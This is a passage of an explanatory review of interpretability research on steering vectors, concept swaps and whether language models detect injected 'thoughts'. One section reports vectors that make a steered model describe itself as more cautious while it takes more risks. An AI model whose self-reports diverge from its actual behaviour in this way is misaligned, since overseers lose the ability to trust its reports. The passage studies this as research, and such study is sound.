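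A vector can fail a letter test and still work in ordinary text, so the experimenters also tried the published Llama 2 vectors from Panickssery and colleagues on open questions. Three LLM judges scored 918 answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The hallucination vector raised hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector greatly increased the preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on written answers (−0.13, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 points. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate or understate a vector's effect on written answers.

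When a researcher builds a Paris vector from multiple-choice questions, the easiest precaution is to rotate the answers so that Paris is A, B and C equally often, and the effects of the letters cancel when the activations are averaged. A better precaution is to record the activations from text without a list of answers.

### A word or a concept

Even without the letters, the vector might work only through the fixed bonuses, αWv, that it adds to the logits. As a control, the researcher can calculate these bonuses and add them directly to the logits of the unsteered model as it writes the goat story. If this puts the farmer in Paris as often and as sensibly as the real injection does, word promotion is enough to explain the result. If the real injection also changes which number the farmer calls for an ambulance, while the bonuses change only how often "Paris" appears, the later layers must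 be using the vector.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a language model can represent concepts and words separately. They trained a second network to reproduce what the MLPs in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku compute, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group of features represents Texas and another represents capitals, and both activate a third group that promotes the word "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and "Austin" but left the features for naming a capital largely intact, and the model named other state capitals.

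Injecting the "Austin" group would make the model write "Austin", and injecting the Texas group might do the same. To tell the injections apart, a researcher could ask for the largest city in the state instead. An injection that represents Texas should then produce "Houston", while one that only makes the word "Austin" more likely will still produce "Austin".

Another language is a good test for similar reasons. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and measured how many features were active on both versions. The overlap was greatest in the middle of the model, while the features near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. A vector that carries a concept at a middle layer should therefore work in languages the researcher didn't use to build it. Wu, Zhao and Chen built their Paris vector from Chinese and English sentences, so a fair test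 of it would use a third language, such as Turkish.

Lindsey and colleagues gave a model prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with English features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. A vector that only made certain English words more likely couldn't produce the French and Chinese answers. However, the synonym swap required unnaturally strong activation. The synonym features were set to six times their usual activation, and the swap began to work at about four times.

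Poems gave an even clearer case. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the final word are often active before it starts the second line. Injecting the feature for "green" changed the final word only when done at the line break, where this planning happens. The effect of a fixed bonus for "green" wouldn't depend on position. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the second line ended with the injected word. Some results strongly suggest that the feature carries a concept. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", the rabbit feature led to "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which doesn't contain the word "rabbit". Others look more like the model had to fit in a particular word, such as a line about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green".

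### Swapping an unspoken step

The most demanding test makes the model use the concept to work out something else. Lindsey and colleagues took the prompt about Dallas, suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Neither "California" nor "Sacramento" was in the prompt, so the model seems to have used California to look up a capital, just as it normally uses Texas.

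The same kind of swap worked for places that aren't US states, but some of these needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they fit less naturally into a computation about states. Concept injection may face the same problem, for example when a city is injected into a story about a mountain pasture. They also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step route, and they chose their examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method gave satisfying results. The swap therefore shows that a concept can work this way inside a model, but not how often this happens.

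*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, gives success rates. For every token in the vocabulary, the experimenters calculated a vector that measures how much, on average over 1,000 prompts, an activation at a given layer raises the chance of the model producing that token, now or later. Unlike the fixed bonuses, these vectors account for what the later layers do. To swap two concepts, the experimenters exchanged an activation's coordinates along the two vectors. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would become one with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged.

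This swap changed the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Across 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, swapping vectors produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

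The vector for "ant" might already contain a little of "6". To check this, the experimenters also swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. If the ant swap had worked by inserting the answer, both should have taken effect at the same depth. The ant swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as we would expect if the model used the concept of an ant to find the number of legs.

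They also tested the same swap on several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This test alone doesn't show that the vector carries the concept, because the swap could just make "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" all more likely, with each question selecting the word that fits. The test is convincing only when combined with the evidence about depth, or when it includes a question whose answer has no natural link to the concept.

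The experimenters had such a question. They showed the model a few lines of text and asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line. For a line of 46 characters, the model answered "F", for forty-six. When they swapped the representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties, it answered "S". It's difficult to see how "S" could be on a list of words that a vector for sixty promotes. (For Paris, a researcher might ask how many letters there are in the name of the city's river.)

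### A concept in one place and not another

Even a successful swap can leave much of the model's behaviour unchanged. The experimenters swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in passages written in Spanish. The model then called the language French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence in the middle of the text, although the swap should have made French the normal language there. The results were similar across all eight passages.

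The model treated the text as French in some ways but not others. It seems to represent the language in more than one form, and the swap changed only the form it uses to answer questions. Lindsey and colleagues did change the language of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers by replacing a different set of features in the first few layers. In the Paris test, a correct ambulance number and a setting on the Seine are therefore separate pieces of evidence, because a vector could produce either without the other.

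The experimenters also tested what an ordinary concept vector contains. They built vectors with the recipe that subtracts the activations for many other words from those for "Tell me about Paris". They then split each vector into a part made of a few token vectors, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice using one part at a time, scaled to the same size. The token part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, using vectors built from several prompts per concept, the token part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

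This resembles the NormBank result, in which a small part of the vector produced nearly all of the effect, but the interpretation is different. In NormBank, the effective part stayed tied to a letter after the letter's meaning changed, whereas here the effective part is defined by words, yet the model uses it to count an ant's legs. A direction tied to the word "Paris" may therefore do more than make that word more likely, and we can find out only by checking how the model uses it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method has clearly found something significant, but warns that it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results. The swap results don't depend on the comparison with a workspace in the brain.

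In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla inspected steering vectors directly, breaking them down into sparse autoencoder features and checking whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature appeared in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no more than chance would produce. The vectors may steer without containing the concept, or the right feature may have been present but missed, since autoencoder features are often poorly labelled.

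### One vector with four meanings

All of this assumes that a direction has a meaning, even if that meaning is hard to identify. Hewitt uses two constructions to dispute this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is a single trained vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, with only one task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write answers with negative sentiment. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a larger multiple of a concept's vector should mean more of that concept, or more confidence that it is present, but here it steers the model towards a different task.

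The second construction is a pair of vectors that each steer well for a different task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, the sum should steer for both original tasks.

Neither result requires anything exotic, since the layers after the injection aren't linear. Suppose that x is the amount of the vector in an activation, and that three neurons together compute

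max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

A group of neurons can produce an output that is 0 when a vector's strength is 1, rises to 1 at strength 2 and returns to 0 at strength 3 and above. Such a group responds only to strengths near 2, and other groups could respond to other strengths. Similarly, for two vectors with strengths a and b, a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 0 when only one vector is present at a strength of 1, and 1 when both are. Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but a language model has more than enough neurons for such effects.

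An obvious objection is that these vectors are artificial. Using gradient descent to find a vector with four meanings doesn't imply that a vector built from texts about Paris has any meaning besides Paris. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of "natural" that would exclude the trained vectors. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object. Hewitt allows that a suitable definition may exist, and invites anyone who relies on the distinction to state and defend one.

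That is a fair challenge to a general theory, but the objection still matters for a particular Paris vector. Ordinary vectors have so far behaved more simply when researchers increased the strength. Applying the Paris vector too strongly made the story about Emily repetitive but didn't change its subject. Bigelow and colleagues used a straight line in log odds, which would be impossible with Hewitt's four-task vector. The constructions show that a model can treat multiples of one direction as unrelated instructions, but not how often it does so with vectors that nobody trained for the purpose.

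Hewitt accepts the weaker hypothesis that some directions may be truly linear and that models may use a direction linearly in some contexts, but rejects relying on this without checking. A test at one steering strength is evidence only about that strength. A researcher who wants to steer a model toward Paris in winter should test the sum of the Paris and winter vectors, even if each works perfectly by itself.

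### Describing a risk-taker and taking risks

A vector may also affect what a model reports about itself differently from what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) examined this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, winning more with each card but risking a loss. In the other, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-description with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. They added the same vectors at the same layers and strength in the games and the questionnaires.

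Kocielnik and colleagues built the vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. They measured effects in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
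| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from descriptions and profiles passed in 31 of 40 comparisons on the questionnaires and in none of 40 on the games. A researcher who built a "risk-taking" vector from descriptions of bold people and then asked the model about itself would conclude that the vector had made the model bold, but the model would still turn over as many cards as before. Raising the strength up to eight times the usual level didn't change this.

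The vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 comparisons on behaviour. But those comparisons used the same game the choices came from, and on the other game the vectors kept only 7 per cent of their effect. So they don't seem to carry a general concept of risk-taking either, and may carry something closer to "turn over many cards".

The instructions appeared to be the exception because they affected both behaviour and self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that some of this came from the wording, because one instruction told the model to "Flip as many cards as possible". They built twelve vectors for irrelevant features, such as large quantities, the answer format and a tendency to agree with questionnaire items, and removed those directions from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, and most of the loss came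 from removing the quantity directions. The own-choice vectors kept 74 per cent. This check may be too strict. Taking more risk in the card game means choosing a larger number, so removing quantity also removes part of the intended behaviour.

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-description. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the instruction and own-choice vectors everything they shared with the groups of vectors that mainly changed questionnaire answers, 92 to 97 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. The two kinds of vector are not fully independent, since deleting directions from the model's activations at every layer reduced the effect more than deleting them from the vector alone. Some of that reduction may come from damage to the model's ability to produce numerical answers.

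Because the directions are nearly separate, one can combine them at will. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a behaviour vector B with a self-description vector S:

v = (1 − β)B + βS, or v = (1 − β)B − βS

and scaled the result to length 1, with β between 0.3 and 0.7. With the plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A model steered in this way can describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

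The evidence covers one trait in four fairly small models, and each measurement is of a single decision rather than a long series of actions. It still counts against using a questionnaire to validate a vector for a trait. The test should include a situation in which the trait would affect what the model does, preferably one unlike the situation used to derive the vector.

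## Asking the model whether a concept has been injected

A researcher can also ask a steered model whether anyone has added a concept to its activations. This is a separate test because a model can talk about a concept without registering anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a vector for "ocean" added, wrongly reported no injected concept but still mentioned the ocean: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

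Detection means that the model reports an injection when there is one, and identification means that it names the right concept. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, which is how often the model reports an injection when there is none. For example, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. It reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one, so its reports didn't distinguish between the two.

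Correctly naming the injected concept is easier to explain away than detecting an injection, because a Paris vector promotes the word "Paris" in any answer. "Yes" isn't a word about Paris, so a model that answers "yes" only when there is an injection must be using some other information. Experimenters therefore usually ask whether there is an injected thought before asking what it is about.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier text. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to say the word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last condition.

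### Fifty words and no false positives

Lindsey told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. The vectors represented 50 randomly chosen words, including "bread", "dust" and "secrecy". Lindsey built them with the "Tell me about" recipe, which compares one word with many others. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

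An LLM judge counted an answer as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last criterion excludes cases where the model detects the injection by reading its own output. In one trial with a late-layer injection, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", then noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

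Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was two thirds of the way through the model. If each word had one trial, that is 10 out of 50, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 33 per cent. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3 per cent. Choosing the best setting on the same words probably inflated Opus 4.1's score a little, but not by enough to explain the difference between its success rate and the false positive rate.

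Several controls test simpler explanations. To check whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". At the strength used in the main experiment, it didn't say "yes" more often. Perhaps the vector made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore told it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

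Random vectors had no effect until their norm matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment. At that norm, Opus 4.1 detected them in 9 of 100 trials. This rate covers detection only, because a random vector has no concept to name, whereas the 20 per cent rate counted only trials in which the model also named the concept correctly.

Subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 was about as effective as adding one. In these trials and those with random vectors, the model named words with no obvious pattern, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. Subtracting concept vectors is a more informative control than adding random ones, because random vectors mostly miss the dimensions that the model uses. The subtraction results suggest that the model can detect a push along a direction it responds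 to, even if that push doesn't correspond to any concept we recognise.

The prompt also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### Injected thoughts, text and prefilled words

An injected vector might act like extra text in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey showed the models a sentence and added the vector for an unrelated word at the sentence's tokens. The models had to say which word they were thinking about in one version of the prompt, and repeat the sentence in another. A judge matched the first answer to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The repeated sentence had to be exactly right. All the models got both answers right well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did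 best.

The vector therefore hadn't overwritten the sentence. But the model could name the word without detecting anything, since the prompt asked for a word and the vector made one particular word more likely. The result also depended on the prompt, because the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

The second experiment used prefilling, where someone other than the model writes the start of its answer. Lindsey asked for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the bread vector at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason for it. A vector for a different word did not reduce the denials as much, and adding the bread vector only after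 the prefilled word didn't have a similar effect.

This is better evidence about content than the first experiment, because a bread vector shouldn't promote the phrase "I meant to say that". The answer depended on whether the injected concept matched the prefilled word. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with a record of what it had planned to say. More simply, the vector may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable response. The model would then be using the concept without any information about its own plans.

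The best layer for this effect was slightly past the middle of the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey's control questions worked for Claude, but a small model fails the same kind of control. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected an injected thought. With the same vectors added, they also asked questions with an obvious answer of "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. They then compared how much the injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No":

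net effect = rise for the question about injection − rise for the obvious questions

If injection raises "Yes" by 2 logits in both cases, the net effect is 0 and the model has shown no sign of detection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999 and the average net effect was −0.006 logits, so all the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes".

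Such a push can't help if the answer is a number. In earlier experiments, described in *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a vector into one of ten sentences given to Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Given two sentences, it could also pick the one with the stronger injection 83 per cent of the time. It could do both only when the injection was in an early layer.

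Accuracy depends heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. In the later paper, Hahami and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found the right sentence every time at the best layer and strength, but only 16.8 per cent of the time on average across all settings. A model can also find the sentence with the most unusual activations without being able to identify the concept that caused them.

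### Guessing "apple"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats Lindsey's main experiment on two much larger open models, using 821 concepts. Its percentages exclude incoherent answers. The first two rows of the table give the average for the layer where it was highest.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct identification | 13.9% | 12.9% |
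| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen named "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses. When prompted only to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent, so "apple" seems to be its default answer. Excluding "apple", its wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial information about the injected concept, we might expect more near misses, such as "cathedral" for "church".

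Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model registers that something is unusual but not what it is. Wrong guesses alone can't establish this, because they come only from trials in which identification failed, and the model could have had access to the content in the other trials. Three further experiments address this possibility.

In the first, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept, such as "Bread". This helped with identification much more than with detection. In Qwen, the largest rise in correct identification at any layer was from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while the largest rise in detection was from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. The visible word alone never caused a false positive.

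They then stopped the injection at the end of the question rather than continuing it through the answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but when the injection was in the middle or late layers, it mentioned the concept far less often than before. Continued steering had therefore supplied many of the correct names. The timing of the guesses fits this explanation, since "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

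Qwen's detection was less reliable than the absence of false positives suggests. At many layers, it reported an injection in *another* model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on settings where it answered "yes" more often about itself. At one of these settings, it still reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered "yes" in 16.3 per cent of coherent answers to a question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow.

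At the selected settings, the original question received more "yes" answers than any of these controls. Lederman and Mahowald used the comparison with the other model to select those settings, which makes it partly circular, so the questions about hands and the cow are a fairer test. The results on those questions are compatible with some real detection, but a good part of the "yes" rate probably reflects a tendency to agree with strange questions that resemble the original one.

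### Separate mechanisms for detecting and naming

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts to study the mechanisms by which Gemma 3 27B detects and identifies an injected concept. To measure identification separately, they prefilled an answer that claimed to detect a thought and had the model name the concept. Detection was highest when they injected the vector in the middle layers, whereas identification with the prefilled answer kept improving towards the late layers.

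They analysed the MLPs with transcoders, which break them down into more interpretable features. Certain features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Many features in earlier layers respond to injections along different directions and reduce the activity of the gates. This weakens the default "No", so the model can answer "Yes".

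When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal activity in injected runs, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, while forced identification fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. The model could still often name the concept after losing most of its ability to report an injection.

This mechanism differs from a general push towards "yes". Removing the features that most directly promoted "Yes" had no noticeable effect on detection. In another test, the experimenters took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the first concept's vector minus the second's, then the reverse. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of these opposite vectors. It detected both in 23.3 per cent of the pairs.

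The ability to detect an injected concept seems to come from training after pretraining. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from several stages, false positives fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on example answers alone did not teach the model to detect injections. The model may have learned a default "No" that an injection can disrupt, which would be a fairly modest form of self-knowledge.

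Macar and colleagues also varied the prompt. One version rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, so the model had no incentive to claim an injection just to bring up the concept. With this prompt, Gemma and Qwen3-235B still detected some injections without false positives. Vaguer prompts produced more false positives and fewer correct detections.

### A signal that the answer leaves out

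A model may also carry information about an injection that doesn't appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added vectors to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed them before asking about the injection. The model therefore had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier tokens. It couldn't infer the answer from the text, which was the same with and without an injection.

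The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The experimenters then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper to the prompt, along with a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. With these additions, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

They also used the "logit lens", applying the output matrix at earlier layers as Billa did. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". A denial is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about the injection. But a high probability of "yes" in the middle of the model doesn't necessarily show that it detected the injection, since the later layers may be correcting a mistake.

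Random vectors of equal norm raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors under the same prompts. The probability barely changed for questions with obvious answers, but it changed by up to 25.8 points for questions the model already answered unreliably, such as whether snakes have eyelids. This suggests that injection also affects answers the model is uncertain about.

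To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. This rules out simple word promotion, because a vector for "truth" should not favour whichever number is next to "truth" in the list. They measured the mutual information between the answers and the injected concepts, which is 0 bits if the two are unrelated and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if the model always chooses correctly. It reached 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts and 1.05 bits with the prompt that had raised detection to 39.9 per cent.

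With the latter prompt, the model chose "programming" in 99.7 per cent of the trials where that was the right answer. But it also chose "programming" in 43 per cent of all trials, although that was the right answer in only one in nine. It hardly ever identified cats or bread. The vectors clearly left some information about their content, but much less than the best individual results suggest.

This seems to contradict the claim that detection is content-agnostic. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and their results support the distinction, since the prompts that gave the most information about the concept had detection rates at chance.

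The model also couldn't identify the type of intervention. A prompt that wrongly described it as a change to the weights worked about as well as the correct description. The helpful document's benefit didn't transfer reliably to other models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, largely because the model reported an injection in 97 per cent of trials without one.

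### An injection or a strange prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the usual design can't distinguish a model that specifically detects injections from one that reports anything unusual. In every injected trial, someone has changed the model's activations and the model's state is also unusual, while in every control trial neither is true. Both models would get the same score.

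They separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it, with no direct change to the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no disturbance, but they also often called the gaslight trials injections.

This first test wasn't entirely fair, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi has some reason to report an unusual thought when the only other option is that nothing happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

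Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes the model's internal states. A model could have access to those states and still misidentify their cause, just as a person can notice a headache without knowing whether it comes from dehydration or lack of sleep. Singh and colleagues agree that a real monitor might not identify the source. They argue only that success in the original experiment doesn't show that the model tracks interventions on its activations.

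Singh and colleagues also think passing the three-way test wouldn't be enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation exceeded a threshold would detect many injections, and its reports would depend on its internal state, but few people would say it was reflecting on that state. They want evidence that the model represents its own processing as such. One test would be to vary the norm and the injection independently and see which one the model's reports depend on.

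### Ten tokens or none

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test to meet several of these objections. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the model must name the one that received an injection or answer "none". The experimenters score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't learn anything from its own text and no judge is needed. These are the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order:

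| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right token after a concept injection | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Named any token after a random injection | 3.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Named any token with no injection | 3.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The models named a token about as often after a random injection as with no injection. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general detector of unusual states, which should have responded to any large disturbance. They also replaced a listed token with the concept word and injected nothing. The models rarely picked out the concept word, so an odd word in the list doesn't explain the result.

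However, the comparison with random vectors is biased in favour of the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues searched the models' English vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, and then tested 100 of these with new tokens. They also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, but didn't select the random vectors. The high scores therefore apply to unusually detectable concepts, and the experiment doesn't show how well the models would do with a typical one.

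A general detector could also produce this pattern if it responded only along directions the model normally uses, which random vectors mostly miss. A stronger control would use vectors matched to real activations and selected for detectability in the same way.

The injections were also very strong. In Gemma, the vector was five times as long as the original activation and was added at the first layer. If the two were perpendicular, rescaling their sum to the standard length would shrink the original activation to 1/√26, or about 20 per cent, of that length. Locating an injection this strong is a rather different task from noticing a slight leaning towards Paris in the middle of a story.

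Zou and colleagues also identified the attention heads involved. One group mainly affects whether the model reports a position, and another affects which position it names. They copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one token and the second group's from a run with an injection at another. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen named the token from the second group's run in 38.0 per cent of trials and the token from the first group's run in 2.9 per cent. Restoring the first group to its normal state made the model report a position less often, even when the second group contained information about the location.

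They argue that this makes the model's report more than a direct translation of the disturbance into a label, and that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection under Lindsey's definition. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, so the two sides can agree on much of the evidence and still disagree about whether to call it introspection. That dispute doesn't affect whether a researcher has inserted a concept.

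### What the answer "Paris" would show

Suppose a model answers, "Yes, I detect an injected thought, and it is about Paris." The two halves of this sentence may have nothing to do with each other. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues measured a detection rate of 39.5 per cent and a forced identification rate of 57.7 per cent. If the two were completely independent, the model would still get both right in

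0.395 × 0.577 = 0.228

or about 23 per cent of trials. That is slightly more than Opus 4.1's success rate in Lindsey's experiment. The models and scoring differ, so this doesn't explain Lindsey's result, but it shows that a respectable rate of correct reports doesn't require the model to have detected Paris in particular. It could detect an unspecified disturbance and name Paris only because of the steering.

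A denial is even weaker evidence about whether the insertion worked. If the farmer walks along the Seine and calls the right number for an ambulance in Paris, the model is using the concept of Paris, even if it then denies the injection. Opus 4.1 failed to report most injections, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found traces of injections even when the model answered "no".

A better test would add the Paris vector while the model processes the goat story, remove it, and then ask the model to pick a city by number from a shuffled list. If the test is repeated with Tokyo's vector, the model should give Tokyo's number. That result would show that information about the particular city remained after the vector was removed and could affect a later answer. Testing whether the model can also identify the injection as the source would require a second version, in which the prompt itself tells the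 model to think about Paris, and a separate question about whether the city came from the prompt or an injection.
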